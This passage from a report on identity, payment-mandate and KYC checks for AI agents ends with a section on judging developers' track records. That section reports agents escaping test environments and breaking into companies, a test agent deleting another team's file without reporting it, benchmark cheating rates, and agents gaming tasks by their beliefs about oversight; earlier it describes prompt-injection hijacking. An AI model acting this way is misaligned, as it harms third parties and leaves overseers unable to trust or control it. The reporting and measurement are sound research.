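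A card can give the agent's name, a logo, contact addresses, a page about the agent and the location of its keys. A separate group of fields describes its behaviour as a bot: whether a user's request or an automatic scan triggers it, what it does with the data it collects, how many requests to expect, and whether it follows robots.txt, the file that lists what bots should leave alone on a website. Guerreiro and colleagues say that every field in this group is only the operator's claim, and they forbid recipients to treat the values as verified behaviour. The name and logo are also self-declared. A valid card shows that whoever controls the web address published it. The service can test the keys, and it can test the contact address by writing to it.

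The card's omissions matter more to a service that wants to judge an agent's origin. The card has no field for the operator's registered legal name, country or owners, or for the model or the company that trained it. The dental firm could fill in every field truthfully without mentioning that it uses a Chinese model.

Guerreiro and colleagues also describe registries, which are lists of cards and key directories. Anyone can publish a registry, so a listing shows only that the entry met the registry owner's requirements. The proposal is unfinished, since several fields still lack a fixed format and it conflicts with the September protocol draft over whether a request may point to a card.

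### What Visa, Mastercard and the vLEI each prove

Payment networks have built on the same kind of signature. Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. An agent that Visa has approved signs its requests, and shops check the signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents, VentureBeat reported. The request also shows that the agent intends to look at or buy a particular product and whether the customer already has an account with the shop, and it can include payment details.

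A valid signature under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol shows only that an agent on Visa's list sent the request and that nobody altered it. *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells shops that the signature shows the request "comes from a trustworthy source", but that assurance depends on how well Visa vets the agents it approves. The protocol offers little evidence of the user's consent, because an agent can state that it intends to buy something its user didn't want.

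Mastercard concentrated on consent. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, introduced a scheme called Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a first draft of the specification, gives the example of a user who asks for a racket and some balls for under $300 from a shop called Tennis Warehouse, then leaves the agent to it. Three layers of signed records support the purchase:

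1. A credential provider, such as the bank that issued the card, signs a record that links the cardholder to a key on the cardholder's device. It lasts about a year.
2. The device signs the user's limits, here the $300 and the shop, and names the agent's key. This record lasts between a day and 30 days. The user approves with a biometric check such as a fingerprint, according to the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for passwordless login.
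3. The agent signs one record of the final payment for the payment network and one of the final basket for the shop. Both last about five minutes, and a shared code ties them together so that nobody can attach the payment to a different basket.

If the user is present, the device instead signs the exact basket and price. The agent only passes on this signed record, which lasts about 15 minutes.

These records are far better evidence of consent than anything in Visa's outline or Web Bot Auth. Software can enforce the amount and the shop, but the racket's brand, colour and size are included only for information. Mastercard leaves dispute resolution out of the specification, so the records can show what the user agreed to but don't settle who pays for a mistake. They also contain very little about the agent's origin. The agent appears in the chain as a key, and anybody might have written the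 software that holds it.

The verifiable legal entity identifier (vLEI) can identify the company behind an agent. It is a signed digital version of the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that identifies companies in financial transactions. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, a non-profit, authorises issuers. An issuer checks a company and the people who represent it, then gives the company a credential, and the company can give credentials to people who act for it. A service can trace the signatures back to the foundation and check whether any of the credentials has been revoked. The record behind the code gives the company's registered name and address, and often its parent company, though the parent may not be the beneficial owner.

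| Scheme | What it proves about the agent | About the user's consent | About the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The holder of a key published at a given web address signed the request | Nothing | Nothing beyond control of that address |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa has approved it | Very little | Whatever Visa checked |
| Verifiable Intent | It holds the key the user named, if the user was away | The exact basket, or the limits the user set | Nothing about the agent's maker |
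| vLEI | Nothing, unless the company signs for the agent's key | Nothing | Its registered identity and who may act for it |

The laboratory could easily obtain all four. The dental firm could set up Web Bot Auth in an afternoon, and a vLEI would help it more than it would help the laboratory, because the firm is little known. The home user can't get a vLEI because they are a private consumer, but Verifiable Intent suits home users well, since it identifies the cardholder and doesn't depend on who made the agent. If the platform signs on behalf of its clients, the proof identifies only the platform.

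### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature doesn't show which model is running. The key belongs to the software around the model, and that software can switch models without changing the key. If the dental firm replaced its Chinese model, the glove supplier would still see the same web address and a valid signature. An auditor's certificate could name the model, but the auditor would have to check again whenever the firm changed it.

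A signed request also doesn't show whether somebody has hijacked the agent. An agent that follows malicious instructions on a web page still has its key and will sign the requests that result. Signed requests would not have stopped Perplexity's Comet from giving away a user's email when it followed malicious instructions on a Reddit page. Verifiable Intent does limit the damage. In the tennis example, a hijacked agent couldn't spend more than $300 or buy from another shop, though it could still buy the wrong racket.

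Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest that a trusted party could search a running agent's history for planted instructions and add the result to the agent's ID. This would detect planted instructions more directly than any signature could, but the checker would have to read everything the user had told the agent. They suggest testing the running agent's behaviour as a possible alternative.

The signer may also be dishonest. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent or whether it is benign. A swindler can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. If that domain gets a bad reputation, the swindler can move to another, which Web Bot Auth is not designed to prevent. The protocol can therefore help an honest firm build a good reputation, but it does little to stop a dishonest one from escaping a bad reputation. To prevent that, a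 service has to know the legal person behind the domain, which requires KYC-style checks.

Outside certifiers can help only if they check what they certify. Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them at all. By one study's measure, the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those without its certificate. Disreputable sites presumably had the most to gain from being certified. A payment company that accepted agent certificates from any issuer could expect disreputable applicants too.

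A missing signature is even less informative. Most web requests carry none, and Meunier and Major warn against concluding from its absence that the sender is automated, human or evading anything. IDs can also implicate the wrong person. If someone steals an ID and sends spam under it, the real owner may lack the expertise to show that it was stolen, so Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to rely on IDs alone.

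### Privacy and selective disclosure

An agent ID can work much like a tracking cookie. Even if the ID contains nothing about the user, shops that record it can combine their data, and a personal agent that runs for months will reveal a good deal about what its user buys and reads. Advertisers could use this to steer the agent towards their products. Attackers could use it to find valuable agents to target, then plant malicious instructions on the sites those agents visit most. The deployer's list of which user has which ID is also a risk, because a hacker could steal it or a government could demand it.

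Meunier and Major say a key should stand for a company or a role, never a particular person. That works for the laboratory, whose millions of users would all appear under one address, but not for the home user. If the home user's agent signs from a personal domain, every signature points to the same household, and changing the keys doesn't help because the domain stays the same. So the ID that exposes the user least is also the least useful for identifying a faulty session. A service that wants to protect users' privacy and still identify faulty sessions would have to ask the deployer for session numbers that change often and mean nothing to outsiders.

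Selective disclosure lets the holder of a credential prove some of the facts in it and keep the rest hidden. Verifiable Intent uses a format called SD-JWT for this. The issuer adds a random number to each fact, runs the two through a one-way function, and signs the results. The user later reveals only the facts a recipient needs, along with their random numbers. The recipient runs these through the same function and checks that the results match what the issuer signed. In the tennis example, the shop would see the basket and the payment network would see the payment.

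The technique hides the contents of a credential but doesn't necessarily prevent tracking. If the user presents the same credential at two shops, both see the same signature from the issuer and can work out that they share a customer. The technique also can't stop a recipient from passing on what it learns. Chan and colleagues suggest that some information, such as a user's verified identity, might be suitable only for government authorities. An ordinary shop could often manage with proof that a real person is responsible for the agent.

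### Government standards work

In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper for a project to demonstrate how companies can apply existing login and authorisation standards to AI agents. It invited comments until 2 April on what information an agent's identity should contain, whether the identity should outlast a single task, and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys. Later that month, NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which combines support for industry-led standards with research on agent security and identity.

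In August 2026 a US intelligence official called for AI agents to have IDs, so the idea has support beyond the standards agencies. NIST's identity project may not help shops much, because its concept paper concentrates on agents that a company runs within its own systems. The company already knows who deployed those agents, whereas a shop has to deal with agents from firms it has never heard of.

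## Know-your-customer checks on developers and deployers

The payment company learns only a web address or a company's name from a valid signature. It still has to find out whether the name belongs to a real business, who owns that business and what it does. Banks have to answer the same questions about every company that opens an account, and most proposals for checking agents borrow from the banks' procedure.

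### How a bank checks a company

Most countries base their rules on the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. When a company applies for an account, the bank does roughly the following:

1. It identifies the company. It takes the legal name, address and registration number and compares them with a certificate of incorporation or a public register.
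2. It finds the beneficial owners. It traces the shares through any parent companies until it reaches people, then checks those people's identity documents. US banks look for anyone who holds at least 25%, plus one person who runs the company.
3. It learns what the business sells, who its customers are, where its money comes from and what payments to expect.
4. It rates the risk from details like the company's country, industry and ownership. A high rating leads to more questions and usually requires a senior manager's approval.
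5. It keeps watching. Software compares the company's payments with what the bank expected, and staff report suspicious ones to the authorities. The bank also updates its file, often every year for a risky customer and every few years for a safe one.

Finding the owners is often the hardest part. A company can belong to a second company abroad, which belongs to a trust, and the bank may have little evidence except the customer's own declaration. Britain publishes a register of the people who control companies. The United States passed a law in 2021 to build a register that banks could consult, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting to it.

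Monitoring works only if the bank already understands the customer's business. If a florist receives a $400,000 transfer from a shipping company, for example, the bank will recognize it as odd only if it knows the customer is a florist.

### The dental firm's file

The payment company could complete most of these checks on the three-person firm in a day or two. The firm would send its certificate of incorporation, a list of shareholders and three passports. To show what its business is, it could add contracts with a few dental practices, a supplier's catalogue and bills from the cloud company. The firm is only eight months old and has no annual accounts, so the payment company would have to accept bank statements instead.

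The Chinese company that trained the model would not appear in this file, because it owns no shares in the firm and gained no control over the firm's business by publishing the model for anyone to download. A bank could therefore follow its procedure in full without learning which model the agent uses.

The firm's narrow business makes monitoring easier, because an agent that buys gloves and filling material has no reason to buy gift cards. But some of the usual warning signs are less useful. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) cites Lev Brodsky's point that a fraud system may flag a 3 a.m. purchase from a cloud server, though this is routine for an agent. Brodsky works at the payments company FinteqHub. The payment company would therefore have to judge the dental agent mostly by what it buys and from whom.

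Some of the most important facts about the agent have no real equivalent in a bank's file:

| Fact | What the firm could show | What would still be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which model version is running | The model's name and a fingerprint of the downloaded file | Whether the agent is really using that file |
| Who can change the agent | A list of people with access to the code, the instructions and the cloud account, plus a log of changes | Whether anybody else has access, such as a thief with a password |
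| Who can stop it | A named person, a phone number and a demonstration | Whether that person will answer at night |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. Because the model is open-weight, the payment company can download its own copy, compute the code and compare the two codes. It couldn't do that with a model that only the laboratory holds. The small firm can therefore offer better evidence on this point than the large one, though neither can easily prove which model is answering at a given moment.

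A bank's list of people who may sign for an account is its closest equivalent to a list of people who can change the agent. A dishonest signatory has to make each bad payment separately, but someone who edits the agent's instructions can alter every later order at every practice that uses it.

The payment company needs to ask who can stop the agent, because even if it froze payments, the agent could keep emailing suppliers or misusing its logins until the firm or its cloud host shut it down. Banks rarely need to ask this about a customer, since they can freeze the account. The payment company could test the firm's control by asking it to pause the agent during a video call.

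### Five checks for agents

Several KYA proposals try to cover these extra facts. The most complete on paper comes from Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, which divides KYA into five checks:

- **Identity:** who operates the agent, and which legal person ultimately stands behind it. The evidence includes a lasting identifier and a record of the operator.
- **Capability:** what the agent can technically do. The evidence includes the model or software version, the agent's tools and its test results.
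- **Authority:** what the agent may do. The evidence includes its mandate, spending limits, approved trading partners and a way to withdraw permission.
- **Provenance:** how a particular action came about. The evidence includes the user's instruction, the data and tools the agent used, and receipts.
- **Recourse:** who can pause the agent, dispute what it did or put it right. The evidence includes a named human owner, a pause control, and insurance or a contract.

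Gong stresses that capability is not authority. An agent may be able to sign transactions without having permission to sign a particular one for a given client in a given country. Identity, capability and recourse mostly concern the developer and deployer, while authority mostly concerns what the user or employer has allowed.

For the dental firm, the capability check would reveal the Chinese model and the recourse check would establish who can stop the agent. There is no separate check for who can change the agent, but Gong wants monitoring to continue after approval because an agent may update, acquire new tools or switch model providers. A new model can make an agent riskier even if its spending limits stay the same. A bank's yearly review would be much too slow to catch such changes, so the payment company would need the firm to report them as they happen.

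Gong's checks include which model the agent uses, but not the record of the company that trained it. The checks are also only a proposal, and Gong concedes that the evidence has no standard format yet. Gong also cites research by Xiong and colleagues on public registers of agents built on the Ethereum blockchain, where many entries were placeholders with no active agent behind them.

Trulioo, a company that sells identity checks, starts with the developer, confirming that the agent comes from a legitimate business. It then locks the agent's code so that only an approved version can run, records the user's permission, and issues a "Digital Agent Passport". Services can look up the passport's status at any time. By "developer", Trulioo presumably means the agent builder, since it locks the builder's code. If the dental firm rewrote its software, the lock should detect the change, but the firm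 might be able to switch models without changing the locked code. This description comes from Trulioo itself and gives no figures on how many applicants the company rejects.

### Who appears in a KYAPay token

A service can't repeat these checks on every request. In *KYAPay Token*, Agarwal and Jones (2026) propose that an outside issuer run them once and give the agent a token, a short signed statement that the agent presents to services. Agarwal works at Skyfire, which develops the system. The latest draft is dated 16 November and, like the Signature Agent Card, is the engineers' own proposal, not an adopted standard.

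The issuer runs KYC checks on people and the equivalent checks on businesses. The token has separate groups of fields for the person or organisation the agent acts for, the "agent platform", and the agent itself. The draft's example token expires after five minutes. Issuers must record how and when they verified each party, and on what evidence, so that somebody can trace a disputed token back to the original checks.

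By default, the service sees only a code for the user. The code stays the same each time the user returns through the same platform, but is different at every other service. An issuer may add a name or email address only if the service needs it and the user has agreed. Every service sees the same details about the platform, so a deployer can build a reputation across many services while its users stay private.

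Under this arrangement, the user's code also changes with the platform, so someone a shop has banned could come back through another platform and look like a new customer. The shop would need the issuer's help to link the two codes.

Agarwal and Jones define the agent platform as whoever hosts the agent, and give both a cloud company and an AI operator as examples. If the dental agent's token named the cloud company as the platform, it would identify the dental practice and the host, but the firm between them might appear only in the agent's name. Even the platform's legal name is optional. The draft has no field for the model or its developer. An issuer could add one, but services that didn't recognise the new field would have to ignore it.

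GLEIF, the foundation behind the vLEI, proposes "Agent Mandate Credentials" for agents that work for companies (GLEIF, 2026). An agent could use these to prove its identity, its delegated authority and its relationship to an organisation. They would show a supplier that the dental practice had authorised the order, and the same method could identify the dental firm if it obtained a vLEI.

### The card networks' framework and two pilots

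The payment networks already check agents before admitting them, each in its own way. Fortune (2026) reported in April that American Express, for example, gives payment credentials only to agents it has verified and authenticates the cardholder separately. An agent builder that wants to work with every network may have to go through several checks.

On 10 September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa (2026) announced that they had begun work on a shared KYA framework. They plan to link each agent to a validated "operator, cardholder, or business", assess agents against common security and behaviour requirements, and monitor them continuously. They didn't list the requirements in the announcement.

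The word "or" matters because it may let an agent qualify through a link to the cardholder alone. That would help the home user, whose agent could then qualify. But the dental firm's agent might also qualify, through a practice's company card, without anybody checking the firm. The framework would then establish who pays for the purchase but not who runs the agent.

The companies also seem to give different accounts of how much they will share. According to the announcement, each network will do its own verification and make its own decisions. But in The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*, Ant's chief innovation officer, Jiang-Ming Yang, says an agent that registers with Ant won't need to register again with Visa or Mastercard. Both could be true if the networks shared an applicant's documents and test results but made their own decisions. If they shared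 the decisions too, a mistake by one network would let a bad agent into all three.

The work is being done through BuildFin.ai, a platform convened by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. It builds on Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which MAS published with banks and technology firms in July. According to Charltons Quantum, SAFR proposes checkpoints that verify and record an agent's planned action before the agent takes it. Fintech News Singapore lists starting payments, submitting trading orders and approving credit applications as examples of such actions.

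These safeguards would apply equally to a famous laboratory's agent and a newcomer's, because they restrict what an agent does, regardless of who made it. They aren't binding, since SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

Two pilots have tested KYA checks on payments between businesses. In the first, which Visa announced on 20 October with the billing companies BILL and Billtrust, BILL's agent pays invoices for BILL's business customers. The agent receives instructions on what to pay and a digital substitute for the customer's payment details, and no person has to authenticate the payment, according to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026). On the supplier's side, Billtrust uses Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol to recognise the agent. The pilot shows that two companies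 that already know each other can identify an agent automatically, but it doesn't test what happens when an unknown firm applies.

J.P. Morgan's pilot tested the user's mandate more thoroughly. Kinexys, the bank's blockchain unit, worked with the South Korean card company Hyundai Card on an agent that keeps enough euros in a company account in Frankfurt. When the agent asks to exchange currency, Kinexys verifies its identity and authority and compares the request with a mandate that Hyundai Card has signed. A Kinexys agent then makes the trade, refuses it or passes it to a person, as Daly reports.

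The identity check was much less demanding. According to the Korean news report *AI 혁신 '룰 메이커' 정태영⋯현대카드, 차세대 금융거래 기술 잇단 검증* (홍, 2026), the test used mock transactions between fictitious companies, Hyundai Card designed the scenario and the permissions, and Kinexys developed both the agents and the system that verified them. Kinexys therefore had no unfamiliar developer to investigate.

| Proposal or pilot | Checks on the developer | Checks on the deployer | The user's mandate |
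|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's five checks | Model or software version, tools and test results | Operator, legal person and who can stop the agent | Limits, approved partners and a record of the instruction |
| Trulioo's scheme | Confirms the builder is a real business and locks its code | None described separately | Records the user's permission |
| KYAPay token | No field for it | The platform's identity, though the platform may be only the host | Identifies the user and can carry a payment amount |
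| Joint framework | Shared tests of the agent, with no details yet | Perhaps, if the agent's link is to its operator | Left to each network's own protocol |
| Visa pilot | Recognises a Visa-approved agent | BILL, a known partner | BILL's instructions on what to pay |
| J.P. Morgan pilot | None needed, since Kinexys built the agents | Hyundai Card, a known partner | Compares each request with a signed mandate |

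Neither pilot covers the common case of customers typing their card details into an agent. JPMorgan Chase began blocking such purchases in November, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). A good KYC file on the agent's maker would not prevent the block, because the bank objects to how the agent got the card.

### Checks by cloud companies

The host is also in a good position to carry out checks, because it already has a contract with whoever rents its computers.

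*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to check customers who rent enough computing power to develop the most advanced models. The government would set the threshold and revise it as technology changed. Cloud companies would verify these customers, keep records and report risky ones. Egan and Heim wanted the scheme to warn the government of dangerous advances and to close a gap in export controls, since a company that can't buy advanced chips might still rent them. They kept the threshold high partly to protect the privacy of ordinary cloud customers.

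In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, including beneficial owners, and collect details such as physical addresses, payment sources and IP addresses. They would have to make their foreign resellers do the same. Cloud companies would also have to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

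The rule was still a proposal at the end of 2025. Its identity checks are based on a January 2021 executive order. Its requirement to report AI training came from President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Neither scheme would help the payment company much. The dental firm trains no models and rents only a few machines, so it would fall far below Egan and Heim's threshold. The Commerce Department's rule would require the cloud company to verify the firm only if the firm were foreign, and the results would go to the cloud company and the government, not to the payment company. The home user's agent runs on a desktop computer, so no cloud company is involved. Still, a cloud company that already verifies its customers could confirm the firm's identity to a service, with the firm's permission.

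### How reliably private firms check

The payment company would probably rely on an outside firm for at least some of these checks, so it needs to know how well such firms do them. The most direct evidence comes from firms that set up companies for clients. Under FATF's standards, these firms are supposed to establish who the real owner will be, usually from a certified copy of a passport.

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this in a field experiment described in their book *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries. They randomly varied the emails. Some appeared to come from harmless customers in low-risk countries, while others hinted at corruption or terrorism, mentioned the international rules, or offered extra money for secrecy.

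In 48% of the replies, firms didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% they didn't ask for any identity documents. Hints of terrorism made firms less likely to reply or to offer an anonymous company, but hints of corruption made much less difference. Mentioning the rules had no reliable effect, while offering extra money made firms less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

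Findley and colleagues didn't complete the purchases, so a firm that asked for nothing in its first reply might have asked later. Many firms never replied, and some of that silence may have been refusal. The emails are also well over a decade old, and firms that sell companies have usually had less supervision than banks. But in a later experiment the same researchers approached banks too, and found that the banks' responses depended little on how risky a customer looked.

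This is a bad sign for KYA issuers, which could easily face the same incentives. An issuer that earns money for each agent it approves has a reason not to ask awkward questions, and a reminder of the rules probably won't change that. The payment company could copy the researchers' method and occasionally send each issuer fake applicants, including one with a borrowed passport and one that offers to pay extra. The results would be much better evidence than an issuer's description of its own procedure, and the company could stop accepting tokens from issuers that approve the fake applicants.

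### The effect on criminal money

Even careful checks may not have much effect on crime. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, Ronald Pol (2020) estimated that anti-money-laundering policy takes less than 0.1% of criminals' money. Pol also estimated that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover, with much of that cost falling on banks and their ordinary customers.

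The estimate depends on very uncertain numbers, including how much criminals earn, which nobody knows. Two years earlier, Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday had argued in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* that the information needed to judge the system was largely missing. If criminals' true income were half the usual estimate, the share recovered would double but still be tiny.

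A stronger objection is that the amount of money confiscated reflects only part of what the rules do. They may deter some crimes and make others more expensive, and bank records help the police even in cases where nobody recovers any money. Pol's figure also reflects the whole system, including police forces that lack the staff to follow up banks' reports, so it doesn't show that the identity checks themselves fail.

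The payment company wants to be able to find the dental firm if something goes wrong, and to make it harder for a swindler to return under a new name. These aims are more modest than stopping money laundering. A swindler who could otherwise return with a new web domain, which costs about $10, would under KYC need a new company and somebody willing to lend a passport, or a careless issuer. That should discourage people who steal small amounts from many shops, but probably not somebody who expects to steal $100,000 at once.

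## Judging the track record of a developer or deployer

To judge how often the dental firm's agent orders the wrong thing, the payment company needs to know what happened when this agent, or others from the same firms, did similar work. A KYC file contains almost none of this information. It can establish that the dental firm exists, who owns it and whom to call at night.

### What counts as a record

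Several kinds of evidence could go into a record. Most of them mean little until somebody divides them by the amount of use.

| Evidence | Divide it by | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents, such as a data leak or a deleted file | Tasks the agent carried out | Firms that look harder find more |
| Disputes, where a customer asks for the money back | Number of payments | They arrive weeks late, and some customers dispute honest purchases |
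| Fraud losses | Dollars paid | One large theft can dominate a small firm's figure |
| Test results | Test runs | The test may not resemble the service's own work |
| Response to failures | Nothing, but count the days from discovery to warning and repair | There are few cases to judge by |

Disputes and fraud losses are mostly evidence about the deployer and the agent builder, while published tests are mostly evidence about the firm that trained the model. A track record should also include court judgments and regulators' penalties, but these raise other problems.

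The number of incidents reported for a maker's agents depends partly on how much they are used. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the public collection Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 incidents of agents misbehaving that users reported on sites like GitHub and Hacker News. It rates 121 of them as severe and nearly four fifths as negligible or minor. Nobody has verified the reports, and there is no figure for how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. A maker with ten times as many users would probably have far more entries even if its agents were safer. The collection is useful for learning what can go wrong, but a service shouldn't rank makers by it.

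Counting incidents also penalises firms that look for them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and Anthropic found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three companies. Scoring firms by incident count alone would have lowered Anthropic's rating because of that review, while a competitor that never checked would have had no incidents counted against it.

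How a firm responds to a failure is harder to score but may be more informative. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later, which seems reasonably quick. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI's teams had spotted agents breaking out of test environments as early as May, while the investigation focused mostly on a single week in July. A service deciding how much to trust OpenAI's agents should care more about what the company did between May and July than about how quickly it confirmed its involvement.

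### One hundred incidents against one

Suppose the laboratory's assistant has made 100 million payments, and 100 of them led to an incident. The dental firm's agent has made 10,000 payments, with one incident. The laboratory's assistant has had a hundred times as many incidents, but its incident rate per payment is a hundred times lower.

| | The laboratory | The dental firm |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 100 million | 10,000 |
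| Incidents | 100 | 1 |
| Observed rate, per million payments | 1 | 100 |
| 95% confidence interval, per million | 0.8 to 1.2 | 2.5 to 557 |

The intervals assume that incidents happen independently and at a steady rate. The laboratory's rate is known to within about 20%. The dental firm's true rate could be anywhere from two and a half to more than 500 times the laboratory's.

The single incident is still some evidence against the dental firm. If its agent were as safe as the laboratory's, the chance of any incident in 10,000 payments would be about 1%. But the payment company may have 500 small clients of this size, and if all of them were as safe as the laboratory, about five would have had an incident by chance. A company that looks closely at clients only after something goes wrong will tend to mistake those five for careless firms.

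Incident rates should also be compared only when the incidents are of the same kind. If the dental firm's one incident was a duplicate order for a box of gloves, which the supplier took back, and the laboratory's hundred include emptied bank accounts, the two rates shouldn't appear in the same table.

### The rule of three

Most small firms will have no incidents to report. A clean record is a good sign, and there is a simple way to work out how much it can establish.

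If each payment goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* payments in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on the failure rate, which is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

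So if the dental agent had made its 10,000 payments without any incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as 300 per million. To show that its rate was below the laboratory's one per million, it would need three million payments without an incident. Sixty practices each ordering five times a week generate 300 payments a week, so this would take the firm nearly 200 years.

Even this bound is generous, because software failures are often not independent. One wrong entry in a price list can spoil every order that night. If most of the risk comes from how each practice has set up its account, the relevant number of trials may be closer to 60 practices than to 10,000 payments, which would put the bound near 3/60, or 5%. The count should also start again, at least partly, when the firm switches models. If the payment company learns of only half the failures, the bound doubles.

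A small firm therefore can't prove that its agent is very safe by running it for a few months. It could instead cite the record of other agents from the same maker. If those agents have made millions of payments, some of that experience may apply to the firm's agent.

### How far a maker's name predicts conduct

The best recent evidence on this comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, launched on 1 December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models, and each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

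*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with whatever scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

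| Model | Maker | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A model's developer is some guide to how much it cheats, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. But it is a poor guide to any particular model. The two Google models had cheating rates of 8.0% and 62.8%, and the rate for Anthropic's Opus went from 14.1% to 4.1% between versions. A payment company that kept a single score for Google would badly misjudge at least one of those two models.

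The ranking also depends on what the test measures. In Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL gave way within 15 different attacks 94.3% of the time, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). For an agent that shops on strangers' websites, being easy to hijack is arguably a worse failing than cutting corners, so a shop might reasonably prefer some of the Google models.

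A cheating rate has limits even for the model it describes. The intervals are wide, such as the 1.2% to 7.8% that Faisal gives for Claude Opus 5.5. Averaging also hides how the cheating is distributed, so a score of 8.0% could belong to an agent that cheats occasionally in all 25 scenarios or to one that cheats every time in two and never in the rest. The rate also doesn't measure whether an agent buys the right gloves, or how well the builder's own software restrains the model.

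Cheating still matters if, as the title of Cawley's 2026 article says, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The idea has some support in Anthropic research from August, cited by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. An agent that deletes another team's file to finish a task might also split a $700 order in two to stay under a $500 limit. So a high cheating rate seems a good reason to enforce limits outside the agent, where it can't get round them, but a low rate doesn't guarantee good purchases.

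The result is most relevant to the dental firm, which runs an open-weight model itself. The four open-weight models in the test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told TechCrunch that a company in this position wants to know there is "reasonable alignment in there by default". If Gray Swan has tested the firm's model, the payment company could look up the results and would learn more from them than from the name of the company that trained the model.

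An earlier set of tests gives slightly more reason to judge an agent by its developer. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July, found cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its hacking exercises, each of five models made 475 attempts to find a hidden string of characters. OpenAI's three models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of attempts and Anthropic's two in 7.8% and 9.1%, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI thinks cheating depends largely on how a developer trains its models, which would explain why models from the same firm had similar rates.

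But the gap between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's worst, 11.4% against 9.1%, is small enough that it could be due to chance. OpenAI did better than Anthropic in Gray Swan's tests, which were run a few months later on newer models. A service that ranked the two firms in July would have had them in the wrong order by December, at least for this kind of test.

The same model can also behave very differently depending on which agents it works with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of those agents still cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat. If the platform's clients let their agents share work, one client's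 bad agent could damage a record that the others had earned honestly.

Tests may miss some of this, because agents can behave differently when they expect someone to check. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's capability. Human and AI judges also make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting loopholes in its tasks, so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count of exploits more reliable, but only for the planted loopholes.

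### Ratings on open registries

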